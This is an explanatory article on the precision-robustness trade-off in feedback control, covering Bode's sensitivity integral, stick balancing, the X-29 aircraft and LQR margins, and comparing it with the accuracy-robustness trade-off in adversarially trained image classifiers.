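# The waterbed effect: the trade-off between precision and robustness in optimal control and machine learning

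## What do precision and robustness mean for a controller and for a classifier?

In control engineering, the waterbed effect means that when a designer uses feedback to make a system better at resisting some disturbances, it gets worse at resisting others. The term is also used more loosely for the claim that, in many kinds of systems, the best design for expected conditions is usually not the best one for disturbed conditions. Control engineers have an exact theorem for their version. Researchers who train image classifiers have found a similar pattern, but it is not obvious that it has the same cause or is equally hard to avoid.

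"Precision" here means nominal performance, or how well a system does under the conditions its designer or trainer assumed. It does not mean the number of digits a computer carries, or the precision in "precision and recall", which is the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct. Robustness is how well the system keeps working when its inputs, its surroundings or the model behind it deviate from those assumptions within a stated set. The set has to be stated because no system is robust to every possible deviation.

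Precision usually comes at the expense of robustness because a designer who knows the conditions exactly can exploit every regularity in them, and a disturbance may break some of those regularities. This trade-off applies only to designs that are already good, since a badly tuned system can often improve on both counts at once. In an interview for *Machine learning in the wild* (Beyer, 2015), Benjamin Recht, a Berkeley computer scientist who works across both fields, described robustness and performance as competing objectives. He added that the most robust system is the one that does nothing, which is literally true for a cruise control.

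### The feedback loop

A car with cruise control has all the parts of a feedback loop. The car is the plant, the engineers' word for the physical process that a controller controls. Its input is the throttle position and its output is the speed. The controller is the software that compares the speedometer reading with the set speed and moves the throttle. Hills are the disturbance; *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) also uses the slope of a road as its example. Errors in the speedometer are measurement noise. A hill changes the speed directly, while a speedometer error changes it only through the controller, which moves the throttle in response to the wrong reading.

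Engineers analyse such a loop one frequency at a time. Long rolling hills push the car perhaps once a minute, while gusts of wind push it every second or two. If the system is linear, meaning that effects scale with their causes and add up, a steady oscillation at the input produces a steady oscillation of the same frequency at the output, only larger or smaller and somewhat delayed. The frequency response describes this scaling and delay with one complex number at each frequency. The number's magnitude is the scaling, and its angle is the delay as a fraction of a cycle. Because a car is heavy, it follows slow movements of the throttle closely and barely responds to fast ones.

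Write P for the frequency response of the plant and C for that of the controller. Their product L = PC is the loop transfer function, which describes what happens to a signal on one trip around the loop. Suppose that at some frequency the hills, with the throttle held fixed, would make the speed swing by D around its set value. With the controller on, call the actual swing x. The speedometer reports x + n, where n is the noise, and the controller pushes against what the speedometer reports:

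x = D − L(x + n)

Solving for x gives

x = S·D − T·n, with S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L).

S, the sensitivity function, is the factor by which feedback shrinks or enlarges a disturbance. T, the complementary sensitivity function, is the factor by which feedback passes measurement noise on to the speed. The two fractions sum to (1 + L)/(1 + L), so S + T = 1 at every frequency for any controller.

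If L = 9, then S = 0.1, and hills that would change the speed by 10 km/h without feedback change it by only 1 km/h. But T = 0.9, so nine tenths of any speedometer error at that frequency becomes a real change in speed. If L = −1/2, the correction comes back at half strength and half a cycle late, so it adds to the change in speed instead of opposing it. Then S = 2, and feedback doubles the change from 10 km/h to 20 km/h.

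Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990) point out in *Feedback Control Theory* that the magnitudes of S and T cannot both be below 1/2 at the same frequency, because S and T add up to one. Designers can live with this because disturbances from hills are slow and sensor noise is mostly fast, so they make S small at low frequencies and T small at high ones. The identity constrains each frequency separately, whereas the waterbed effect connects what happens at one frequency with what happens at another.

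The loop's nominal performance is how small |S| is at the frequencies where the disturbances lie. Robustness mostly concerns errors in the model. The designer worked from some P, but the real car may have five passengers or a worn engine. Doyle and colleagues write the real plant's output as (P + Δ)u + n, where u is the controller's command, Δ the error in the model and n the noise or disturbance, and they let Δ and n range over sets fixed in advance. Model error can make the loop unstable, so that an oscillation grows instead of dying out. The risk is greatest when L comes near −1, where 1 + L is zero and the formula for x divides by zero. The distance from L to −1 is |1 + L|, which equals 1/|S|, so the peak sensitivity, the largest value of |S| over all frequencies, shows how close the loop comes to instability.

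Åström converts peak sensitivity into stability margins. With a peak of 2, the loop is guaranteed to stay stable if the car responds to the throttle up to twice as strongly as the model predicts, or if its response lags by up to roughly 30 degrees more of phase. With a peak of 1.4, these margins increase to a factor of 3.5 and about 42 degrees. Doyle and colleagues give 2 as a typical upper limit for the peak.

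T also affects robustness. The loop tolerates any stable error in P that is smaller, relative to P, than 1/|T| at each frequency. Because S + T = 1, this already creates a small trade-off between precision and robustness. If the model could be wrong by up to twice the plant's response at some frequency, |T| must stay below 1/2 there, so |S| must be above 1/2, and feedback can remove less than half of the disturbance.

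Switching the controller off makes C zero, so L is zero, S is 1 everywhere and T is 0. No speedometer error reaches the wheels, and no mistake in the model can destabilise the car, but every hill changes its speed without any correction. This is Recht's system that does nothing, and it is an option only because a car is stable without control. A stick balanced on the palm, the teaching example in Leong and Doyle's *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016), falls if the controller does nothing.

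### The classifier

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, the parameters θ. Training adjusts θ to lower the average loss over many labelled examples. The loss on an example is high when the network gives little weight to the right label. The classifier's nominal performance is its clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs that the trained network classifies correctly.

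An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. In an example from the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a network labels a picture of a panda correctly, but answers "wombat" once faint noise is added. A person sees no difference between the two pictures. An attacker computes the noise for that particular picture, rather than choosing it at random, by searching for the change that increases the network's error most.

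Errors that are not random can add up to much more than random ones. In the interview with Beyer, Recht illustrates this by adding up twenty numbers, each either plus one or minus one. Someone choosing them to make the sum large gets 20. Coin flips usually give a total of around five or less, and they reach 20 about once in a million tries. Ordinary training deals with random errors, which average out over a large data set, while the errors in an adversarial example are chosen deliberately.

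A classifier's robustness is defined relative to a perturbation set, the collection of changes an attacker may make to an input. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) allowed every pixel to change by at most some small amount ε. This set only roughly approximates the changes a person would not notice, and they called for more comprehensive notions of similarity. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation in the set.

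A robust accuracy is meaningful only when the set of allowed perturbations is specified. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) reports that the same network scores 57.05% when the attacker faces a fixed limit on each image, and 42.99% when the limit applies to the average over all images, which lets the attacker make larger changes to images that are easy to flip.

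The allowed perturbations normally include leaving the image unchanged, so a network's robust accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy. A gap between the two is therefore not evidence of a trade-off. A trade-off would appear in a comparison between networks, if the one with higher robust accuracy had lower clean accuracy.

The standard way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, which means training on inputs perturbed to make the error as large as possible. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum. With B for the perturbation set, δ for a perturbation, x for an input and y for its correct label, the task is to find

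min over θ of E[ max over δ in B of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over examples (x, y). The inner maximum is the attack: for each picture, find the allowed change that hurts most. The outer minimum is the training: choose parameters that keep the loss low even so. The formula still averages over pictures and takes the worst case only over perturbations.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. A fast approximation takes one step. It finds whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction. Mądry and colleagues favoured projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps and moves the picture back inside the set whenever a step leaves it. Training then updates θ on the resulting pictures. The search might stop at a mediocre attack and miss a far worse one. To test this, they restarted the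 search 100,000 times on each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that attacks of this kind rarely do much better, though they concede that it does not rule out an isolated bad case that the search never finds. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their trained networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

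The system that does nothing has a counterpart here, a classifier that answers "panda" to every input and so gives the same answer under any perturbation. Chan (2020), in the lecture slides *Robustness and Accuracy Trade Off*, describes such a classifier as absolutely robust but useless. Whether it counts as robust depends on the definition. *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* (2022) defines robustness as the prediction staying unchanged under attack, and by that definition the classifier is perfectly robust. But on ten equally common classes its robust accuracy is only 10%, the same as its clean accuracy. A trade-off between clean accuracy and unchanging answers is therefore almost unavoidable at this extreme. A trade-off between clean accuracy and robust accuracy is more surprising, because robust accuracy counts only correct answers.

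### The waterbed, and three claims that share its name

When you press down on one part of a water-filled mattress, another part rises. Doyle and colleagues compared this to |S|, which rises at some frequencies when it is pushed down at others. They used the name "waterbed effect" for a theorem that they credit to *On H∞-optimal sensitivity theory for SISO feedback systems* (Francis and Zames, 1984). The theorem covers only non-minimum-phase plants, a class that includes systems whose first response to a command goes the wrong way. Doyle and colleagues kept it separate from the older area formula of Hendrik Bode, the engineer whose 1945 book founded this line of work. The name has since been used more loosely, and *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) applies it to Bode's formula itself. That paper also repeats a rival label from the control engineer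 Gunter Stein, "conservation of sensitivity dirt", which has not caught on but is arguably more accurate.

Once the name travels beyond control theory, it covers three different claims.

One kind of trade-off claim is that some total is conserved. Bode's integral is the standard example. Under certain conditions, the logarithm of |S| summed over all frequencies is the same for every stabilising controller, so lowering |S| at some frequencies must raise it at others. Proving such a claim requires a derivation showing that the total is the same for every design in a stated class.

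Another claim is that two goals have a trade-off curve, a set of designs for which neither nominal performance nor robustness can improve without some loss of the other. No sum has to stay fixed along the curve, and the same gain in one goal can require a small loss of the other at some points and a large loss at others. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (2019) proves such a trade-off for linear estimators, which a controller can use to work out a system's state from sensor data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves one for classifiers in a deliberately simple setting. Proving such a trade-off requires showing that no allowed design does better on both goals than the designs on the curve, and that no single design is best at both.

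The weakest claim is that, among the networks trained so far, the more robust ones tend to be less accurate on clean inputs. Establishing this correlation requires measuring many networks with the same perturbation set and comparably strong attacks. Even a very tight correlation would not show whether someone could train a new network that is both more accurate and more robust than the existing ones.

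## Why does feedback that suppresses some disturbances amplify others?

On its own, the identity S + T = 1 would allow feedback that removes nine tenths of every slow disturbance and never enlarges a fast one. Bode's sensitivity integral rules this out for nearly every loop that an engineer can build. Suppose that the plant and the controller are each stable on their own, that the closed loop is stable too, and that L shrinks at high frequencies at least as fast as 1/ω². Then

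∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0

where ω is frequency in radians per second (one cycle per second is about 6.3 rad/s) and S(jω) is the sensitivity function at that frequency. The logarithm is negative where feedback shrinks a disturbance and positive where feedback enlarges it, so the two areas must cancel. They cancel for every stable controller that keeps the loop stable.

For example, if feedback holds |S| at 0.1 from 0 to 1 rad/s, the area between ln |S| and zero is ln 10, or about 2.3, and an equal area has to lie above zero at higher frequencies. Spreading that area evenly over the next 2 rad/s raises |S| to 3.2 there, while spreading it over the next 10 rad/s raises |S| to only 1.26. The two areas are equal on a linear frequency axis, but they don't look equal on the logarithmic axis that engineers usually use.

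Bode worked on feedback amplifiers, and Isaac Horowitz applied his results to control in the 1960s, according to Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997) in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*. The integral was slow to enter the curriculum. Stein (2003), in the printed version of his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, recalls meeting it only once in his education, in an optional reading. The "dirt" in his label for the law comes from a comparison with ditch digging: suppressing disturbances at low frequencies amplifies them at others, just as dirt dug from a ditch has to be piled up somewhere else. Software for LQG or H-infinity design, which picks a controller by minimising a cost function, is a more powerful tool for shaping the response, but it doesn't remove this trade-off.

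### Why some amplification is unavoidable

Feedback amplifies a disturbance when the correction comes too late. A mass pushed by a steadily oscillating force moves half a cycle behind the force, and the size of the movement falls as 1/ω². At high frequencies, L is therefore a small negative number, roughly −c/ω² for some positive constant c, so 1 + L is slightly less than 1 and S = 1/(1 + L) is slightly more than 1.

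A Nyquist plot, which traces L(jω) through the complex plane as ω increases, shows the same thing. The distance from L(jω) to −1 is 1/|S|, so feedback amplifies disturbances at frequencies where the curve is inside the circle of radius 1 around −1 (illustrated in *Multivariable Robust Control*, Schuster, 2025). The curve must end at 0, which is on the circle. If L rolls off as −c/ω², the curve approaches 0 from the left, inside the circle.

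Seron and colleagues plot the curve for L = 1.5/(1 + s)², where s stands for jω. In this loop, feedback reduces a constant disturbance to 0.4 of its size and suppresses disturbances up to 1.32 rad/s. Above that frequency, |S| exceeds 1, peaks at 1.17 near 2.1 rad/s, and then falls back towards 1 without reaching it. The amplification is mild because the loop suppresses disturbances only modestly.

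### Deriving the integral

The proof extends S from the frequencies jω to all complex numbers s = σ + jω. A signal of the form e^(st) grows with time if σ is positive and dies out if σ is negative, so the right half of the complex plane corresponds to growing signals. A pole of a transfer function is a value of s at which the function becomes infinite, and a zero is a value at which it equals 0. A system with a pole p in the right half-plane is unstable because even the smallest disturbance makes its output grow like e^(pt).

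In the right half-plane, ln S is undefined only where S is infinite or zero. S is never infinite there, because the closed loop is stable. S is zero only where L is infinite, and L has no poles there, because the plant and the controller are stable. So ln S is analytic in the right half-plane, meaning that it has a derivative at every point. By Cauchy's theorem, its integral around any closed path there is zero.

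Take a path that runs up the imaginary axis from −jR to jR and returns along a semicircle of radius R through the right half-plane. On the axis, ln S equals ln|S| + j·arg S, where arg S is the angle of S. The magnitude is the same at ω and −ω while the angle changes sign. The angles therefore cancel, and the straight part of the path contributes

2j ∫₀^R ln|S(jω)| dω.

On the semicircle L is small, so ln S = −ln(1 + L) ≈ −L. If L ≈ c/s² there, its size is about c/R², and the semicircle is πR long. Its contribution is therefore at most about πc/R, which vanishes as R grows. The integral around the whole path is zero and the semicircle contributes nothing in the limit, so the integral of ln|S| along the axis must be zero.

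Emami-Naeini and de Roover prove the result without Cauchy's theorem. For a stable plant and controller, they show that the integral equals π/2 times the sum of the closed-loop poles minus the sum of the open-loop poles. A pole further to the left means a faster response, so the integral measures how much feedback speeds up the system overall. When L falls off at least as fast as 1/s², feedback cannot change the sum of the poles. If the designer moves one pole to the left, others move to the right by the same total amount, and the integral stays at zero.

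### Loops that roll off slowly

The semicircle stops being negligible if L falls off only as K/s. The integrand then shrinks exactly as fast as the path lengthens, the semicircle contributes πjK however large R is, and the result changes to

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = −πK/2.

Here feedback can suppress more than it amplifies. Emami-Naeini and de Roover's example is L = (s + 1)/s², for which K is 1 and the integral is −π/2. This loop still amplifies disturbances at all frequencies above 1 rad/s, with |S| peaking at about 1.15. Seron and colleagues give an example that amplifies disturbances at no frequency. If L = K/(s + 1) with K positive, then S = (s + 1)/(s + 1 + K), and |S| is below 1 at every frequency. A larger K makes the integral more negative, so in such loops the integral depends on the controller.

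L = K/(s + 1) roughly describes a cruise control in which the throttle sets the force on the car at once and the controller pushes in proportion to the speed error. This model escapes the waterbed effect only because it leaves out lags. A real engine takes time to respond and a speedometer takes time to register a change, and each lag steepens the roll-off. Chen observes in *Essentials of Control Systems* that the gain of practical mechanical systems usually falls off faster than 1/s.

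A pure time delay also removes the exception for loops that roll off only as 1/s. Seron and colleagues prove that with any delay τ in the loop, however short, the integral for a stable plant and controller is again zero. The delay multiplies L by e^(−sτ), which is so small over most of the semicircle that L's contribution vanishes. A very short delay does little harm in practice, since the compensating amplification is faint and occurs at frequencies around 1/τ. Still, the exception applies more to idealised models than to hardware.

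### Unstable plants

Some plants fall over without control. If L has a pole p in the right half-plane, S is zero at that point, ln S is infinite there, and the argument above fails. The remedy is to multiply S by (s + p)/(s − p). On the imaginary axis this factor has magnitude 1, so it leaves |S(jω)| alone, and it cancels the troublesome zero. Cauchy's theorem applies to the product. On the large semicircle the logarithm of the new factor is about 2p/s, which contributes −2πjp, and the straight part of the path has to make up for it. With several unstable poles the contributions add:

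∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(p)

where Re(p) is the real part of each pole. This extension is due to Freudenberg and Looze (1985), in *Right half plane poles and zeros and design tradeoffs in feedback systems*. Stein heard Freudenberg present it at a conference in 1983, where someone in the room remarked that it was just a version of Jensen's theorem, an old result in complex analysis. Stein thought the remark may have cost the result some attention that it deserved.

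For an unstable plant, the area of amplification must exceed the area of suppression by a fixed amount, even if the designer asks for no suppression. This amount is larger for plants that diverge faster, and any unstable poles in the controller add to it. The designer can't avoid it by giving the controller a zero at p, because that would remove p from L but leave the growing motion in the plant.

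### Spreading the amplification thinly

A high peak in |S| at high frequencies amplifies fast disturbances and also means a small stability margin. Better suppression of slow disturbances therefore reduces robustness, even if no fast disturbance ever arrives.

Mathematically, however, Bode's integral by itself doesn't imply a high peak, as Seron and colleagues acknowledge. The integral fixes an area but not its height, and only the height threatens stability. Because the frequency axis is infinitely long, a designer could spread the amplification over a very wide range and keep |S| barely above 1 throughout. In the example of tenfold suppression up to 1 rad/s, a ceiling of 1.01 would require a band about 230 rad/s wide.

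Stein replied that a thin layer is much harder to build than it looks. To keep ln|S| at a small constant value ε, the designer must hold the Nyquist curve on a circle of radius about 1 − ε around −1 over the whole band, which takes more than keeping L small. Hardware follows its model only up to some frequency, beyond which parts of the structure begin to bend, the computer samples too slowly, and the model leaves out too much. Stein called this limit the available bandwidth, written here as Wa. Above Wa, the designer can count on little except that L becomes small quickly. Because the law applies to the real loop rather than the planned one, suppression and amplification must balance almost entirely below Wa.

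Seron and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Suppose that above Wa the size of L stays below δ(Wa/ω)^(1+k), with δ less than 1/2 and k positive. Then the area above Wa, whether positive or negative, is at most 3δWa/(2k). If the designer also holds |S| at or below α from 0 up to a frequency W1, the highest value M that |S| reaches between W1 and Wa satisfies

ln M ≥ [π Σ Re(p) + W1 ln(1/α) − 3δWa/(2k)] / (Wa − W1).

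For a stable plant with δ = 0.1 and k = 1, tenfold suppression up to a fifth of the available bandwidth forces a peak of at least 1.47, which most designers would accept. Tenfold suppression up to half the available bandwidth forces a peak of at least 7.4. At a peak of 7.4, the loop is guaranteed to remain stable only for gain increases of up to about 16%. A finite bandwidth therefore turns the conserved area into a trade-off between performance and robustness, and the minimum peak rises steeply as W1 approaches Wa.

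### Loops with a finite waterbed

For some loops, the objection fails regardless of the hardware. A plant with a zero in the right half-plane first responds in the wrong direction. Schuster illustrates how two competing effects cause this with the transfer function 1/(s + 1) − 2/(s + 10). The second term quickly pushes the output down, while the first acts more slowly but eventually outweighs it. The transfer function is zero at s = 8.

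At such a zero z, L is zero and S equals 1, whichever controller the designer picks. A formula of Poisson's gives the value of a suitable function at a point in the right half-plane as a weighted average of its values along the imaginary axis. Applied to ln|S|, with the same correction for unstable poles as before, it leads to Freudenberg and Looze's second integral. For a real zero z,

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| · 2z/(z² + ω²) dω = π Σ ln|(z + p)/(z − p)|

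and the right side is zero if there are no unstable poles. The formula needs no assumption about roll-off. The weight 2z/(z² + ω²) fades at frequencies above z, and over the whole axis it adds up to π. Amplification at very high frequencies therefore counts for almost nothing, and spreading it out there doesn't help.

Half of the total weight lies below z. If feedback suppresses disturbances tenfold at all frequencies up to z, the other half must balance this, so |S| must reach at least 10 somewhere above z. The corresponding bound in Seron and colleagues gives a peak of at least 2.6 for tenfold suppression up to z/2, and at least 1.17 for tenfold suppression up to z/10. These figures quantify the theorem of Francis and Zames. The practical advice is to keep the loop's bandwidth well below the zero, and Schuster's rule is to keep it under z/2.

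An unstable pole pulls the other way, because the controller has to act faster than the plant diverges. Schuster's rule for this case is a bandwidth above 2p. A plant with both therefore needs z to be more than about four times p. If the two lie close together, no controller does well. Chen derives the bound

peak of |S| ≥ |z + p| / |z − p|

from the fact that S equals 1 at z and 0 at p.

The waterbed effect is also confined to a finite frequency range in loops that run on a computer. A controller that samples its sensors at fixed intervals can't distinguish frequencies above half the sampling rate from lower ones, so the integral stops there. In their companion paper on discrete time, Emami-Naeini and de Roover find that the integral is again zero for stable loops and positive for unstable ones. Chen adds that the roll-off condition is no longer needed as long as the loop doesn't respond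 to a sample at the instant it is taken. Holding each command constant until the next sample already smooths out fast changes.

A similar law governs how the loop amplifies measurement noise. If L grows at least as fast as 1/s² when s approaches zero, and has no zeros in the right half-plane, the integral of ln|T|/ω² is zero. Each zero z in the right half-plane adds π/z to the integral, and Seron and colleagues show that a delay of τ adds πτ/2. Dividing by ω² gives low frequencies most of the weight, so suppressing noise at high frequencies requires little amplification elsewhere.

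### Balancing a stick

Balancing a stick on the palm is an example of the unstable case. A long broomstick is easy to balance, a shorter stick is difficult, and a pencil is impossible to balance. A stick of length ℓ with all its mass at the top has an unstable pole at p = √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A shorter stick has a larger p, so it falls faster.

Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at about 2 cycles per second, or 12.6 rad/s, because of the limits of eye, brain and arm. If the person only wants to keep the stick up, and so spreads the unavoidable amplification evenly over that range, |S| is exp(πp/Wa) throughout, or roughly exp(p/4) at this bandwidth. That is 1.7 for a 2-metre stick, 2.2 for 1 metre, 4.2 for 30 centimetres, and about 12 for 10 centimetres. Stein saw the curve turn sharply upwards below about 45 centimetres. When |S| is that large, any small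 clumsiness makes the loop unstable.

Leong and Doyle study the same task but replace the bandwidth limit with a reaction delay τ. They bound T instead of S, because T describes how errors in what the person sees are amplified. T must equal 1 at an unstable pole p, so the delay forces the peak of |T| to be at least exp(pτ). With a delay of 0.3 seconds, typical for a task that depends on vision, the bound is 2.6 for a uniform stick 1.5 metres long, which in their model behaves like a point mass at 1 metre. For a stick half as long, the bound is 3.9.

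Where the person looks matters even more. Watching a point low on the stick, with the rest out of sight, adds a zero in the right half-plane. At the frequency associated with this zero, the point watched can stand still while the stick swings. Leong and Doyle's formula then multiplies the bound by (q + p)/|q − p|, where q is the zero. If the person balancing the 1.5-metre stick watches a point half a metre above the hand, the bound rises from 2.6 to about 16, which is far worse than halving the stick and watching its tip. Readers can check this with an extendable pointer and a cap whose brim hides the top. Weight hardly affects the bound, so by this measure a 20-kilogram gym bar is no harder to balance than a light stick, though it is more tiring to hold.

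Schuster works out the extreme case, in which the controller measures only the position of the hand, not the rod. If the rod weighs a tenth as much as the hand, z and p differ by only about 5%, and no controller can bring the peak of |S| below 42. Better control software can't get around this limit, so the fix is to move the sensor.

### The X-29

The X-29 was an American research aircraft with wings swept forward. Its lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so a slight rise of the nose produced a force that raised the nose further. The designers wanted some of this instability because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down to keep it level, which adds weight and reduces lift. They planned for mild instability at supersonic speed, but the point where lift acts moves forward at lower speeds, which made the aircraft highly unstable. Its most unstable pole was at p = 6 rad/s, about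 the same as that of a one-foot stick balanced upright.

Stein listed the limits on the available bandwidth, Wa. The sensors worked up to about 120 rad/s, the aerodynamic forces were predictable up to about 100, and the actuators that moved the control surfaces followed small commands up to about 70. The flight computer handled signals accurately only up to 30 or 40, and he expected the fuselage to start bending at about 40. He therefore set Wa at 40 rad/s.

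The estimate needs one more assumption, about the shape of |S|. Stein let it rise in proportion to frequency up to W1, the limit of good performance. From W1 to Wa it stays flat at the peak value M, since a flat top is the lowest way to hold a given area, and above Wa it is 1. The first stretch contributes W1(ln M − 1) to the integral, and the second contributes (Wa − W1) ln M. Setting their sum equal to πp gives

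M = exp[(πp + W1)/Wa].

With p = 6, W1 = 3 and Wa = 40, M is about 1.73, and Stein reads about 1.75 from his graph. Most of this is due to the instability, since M would still be 1.60 if W1 were zero. Requiring good performance up to 10 rad/s would raise M to 2.06.

American military standards required a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin of a factor of two. A peak of 1.73 satisfies the gain requirement but guarantees only about 34 degrees of phase. When Stein rounded off the corners of his idealised curve to get a buildable loop, the best phase margin was 35 degrees. To guarantee 45 degrees, the peak must be no higher than about 1.31. With W1 at 3 rad/s, that would have needed an available bandwidth of roughly 82 rad/s, twice what the aircraft had.

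Several design teams searched for a controller that met the standard, but none found one, and they argued for a long time about what the others were doing wrong. The aircraft flew with a special exemption and completed 374 test flights without incident. Stein complained that a back-of-the-envelope calculation would have settled the argument at the start. He concluded that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole.

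### How far to trust the estimate

In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, NASA engineer Grauer (2025) rebuilt six detailed linear models of the X-29 from NASA documents. The conservation law held to every decimal place he printed. For one flight condition, he computed the integral for the basic loop, again after adding sensors and filters, and again after adding a lead network, a filter that offsets some of the lag. The curves of |S| looked quite different, but each integral came to 9.5872, which is π times the unstable pole of 3.0517 rad/s.

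Grauer agreed with Stein's figure of 40 rad/s for the available bandwidth but not with his reasons for it. The first bending modes lay near 70 rad/s and the computer was fast enough, so neither set the limit. It came instead from the actuators' slow response, at about 20 rad/s, combined with the control law. In the model Grauer examined most closely, the effective bandwidth was about 25 rad/s in the basic loop, fell to 16 with sensors and filters, and rose to 40 with the lead network. These results suggest that a designer can extend the available bandwidth at least somewhat, whereas Stein had described it as a property of the hardware that no controller could change. This weakens the claim that no controller could achieve a peak below 1.73, because the formula treats the available bandwidth, Wa, as fixed. Someone who used the actuators' 20 rad/s for Wa at the outset would have predicted a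 peak of 3.0, which was too pessimistic.

The table sets Stein's formula, with W1 = 3 and Wa = 40, beside the values in Grauer's models.

| Flight condition | Control system | Unstable pole (rad/s) | Peak by the formula | Peak in the model | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.26 | digital | 1.51 | 1.21 | 1.3 | 49° |
| Mach 0.26 | analog backup | 1.52 | 1.21 | 1.3 | 46° |
| Mach 0.70 | digital | 2.86 | 1.35 | 1.8 | 45° |
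| Mach 0.70 | analog backup | 3.05 | 1.37 | 1.7 | 39° |
| Mach 0.90 | digital | 5.12 | 1.61 | 2.7 | 35° |
| Mach 0.90 | analog backup | 5.18 | 1.62 | 2.0 | 35° |

The formula gives the right trend, and at the most unstable conditions the phase margin matches Stein's 35 degrees. But the actual peaks are all higher than the formula predicts, in one case by two thirds. This is expected, because the formula gives a best case that assumes a perfectly flat top.

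Available bandwidth also shrinks when signals are large. An actuator can move a control surface only so fast, so it can follow a small command at frequencies where it can't keep up with a big one. Stein connects this with the crash of a prototype of the Saab JAS-39 fighter in February 1989. The JAS-39's instability was only about half as severe as the X-29's, but its control surfaces reached their maximum speed and the aircraft began to oscillate. Saab redesigned the control laws, and a second aircraft crashed in 1993 for similar reasons before another redesign succeeded. A designer can guard against this by assuming a lower Wa from the start, but Bode's integral then implies a higher peak.

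Grauer wanted the estimate for the X-59, a quiet supersonic aircraft under development at NASA and Lockheed Martin. Its worst pole, 3.1 rad/s, is about half that of the X-29, but its structure begins to bend at 33 rad/s, so its designers have less bandwidth to work with. With an available bandwidth of 25 rad/s and W1 between 1 and 10, Stein's formula puts the peak for that pole between 1.5 and 2.2. A curve that Grauer fitted to 203 detailed models gives about 2.7. The gain and phase margins of those models were still acceptable when he measured them directly, because a peak in |S| sets only a lower bound on the margins. He concluded that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set limits for a real design.

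The estimate is better suited to the stage before a controller exists, when nobody has detailed models to measure. In *Controller Agnostic Design Metrics for Stochastic Disturbance Rejection*, Monteiro, Kolmanovsky and Cesnik assume a shape for S that satisfies Bode's integral, then compute how often random disturbances would push a proposed supersonic aircraft past limits such as its maximum angle of attack during landing. Aircraft designers can then compare how hard different airframes would be to control while they can still change the airframe's shape.

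## Why can an optimal controller be fragile, and what does making it robust cost?

Bode's integral limits every linear controller, but it doesn't help an engineer choose one. Engineers usually define an objective, such as squared error plus squared control effort, and compute the controller that minimises it. The result is optimal for the engineer's model of the plant. Until the mid-1970s, control theorists neglected how such controllers behave when the plant differs slightly from the model.

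### LQR and its guaranteed margins

The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, starts from the plant's state x, the set of numbers that determines what the plant will do next under given inputs. For a stick balanced on the palm, the state includes the stick's angle and how fast that angle is changing. The model is ẋ = Ax + Bu, where ẋ is the rate of change of x, u is the control input, and A and B are matrices. The designer picks two weight matrices, Q and R, and minimises the total over time of

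xᵀQx + uᵀRu.

A large Q penalizes deviations heavily, and a large R does the same for control effort. The optimal controller is u = −Kx, where K is a constant gain computed by solving a quadratic matrix equation called the Riccati equation.

The one-state plant ẋ = ax + u is unstable when a is positive. For the cost qx² + u², the Riccati equation is k² − 2ak − q = 0, and the optimal control is u = −kx with gain k = a + √(a² + q). If a = 1 and q = 3, then k = 3 and the closed loop follows ẋ = −2x. If the actuator delivers m times the commanded force, the loop follows ẋ = (a − mk)x, which is stable as long as m is greater than a/k. Because k is always more than 2a, the loop remains stable even if the actuator loses half its strength or becomes stronger by any factor.

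The same example shows what happens at each frequency. Here L(jω) = k/(jω − a), and some algebra gives

|1 + L(jω)|² = 1 + q/(ω² + a²).

So |1 + L| is always at least 1. Rudolf Kalman proved this inequality for LQR controllers with any number of states. It implies that the loop tolerates any increase in gain, a 50% reduction in gain, and a phase error of up to 60 degrees, as Molander and Willems note in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*. These margins follow because the Nyquist curve stays outside the circle of radius 1 around −1, which covers the real axis from −2 to 0. Multiplying the gain by m has the same effect as moving the critical point from −1 to −1/m, which stays inside the circle for every m above 1/2.

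The inequality also means that |S| is at most 1 at every frequency, so feedback never amplifies a disturbance. This is consistent with Bode's integral only because LQR assumes that the controller measures the whole state instantly and without error, which makes L fall off as slowly as 1/s.

Many plants have several inputs, and the gains of all of them may be wrong at once. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, credit P. K. Wong's 1975 MIT master's thesis with the proof that LQR tolerates such simultaneous errors. Safonov and Athans (1977), in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, extended the guarantee to phase errors and to some nonlinear and time-varying changes in the plant. MIT's lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) give the guarantee for a single input. If the plant's true response is 1 + δ times the modelled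 one, the loop remains stable for every complex δ whose real part is at least −0.5, provided that both weights are positive and the cost has no terms mixing x and u.

A designer can increase these margins by multiplying the gain K by a factor h, which gives a phase margin of at least arccos(1/(2h)). In MIT's example of a magnetic levitation device, tripling the gain of an LQR controller gave a phase margin just above 80 degrees. A simple controller acting on the error and its rate of change had a phase margin of less than 30 degrees, and its control effort peaked at a similar level.

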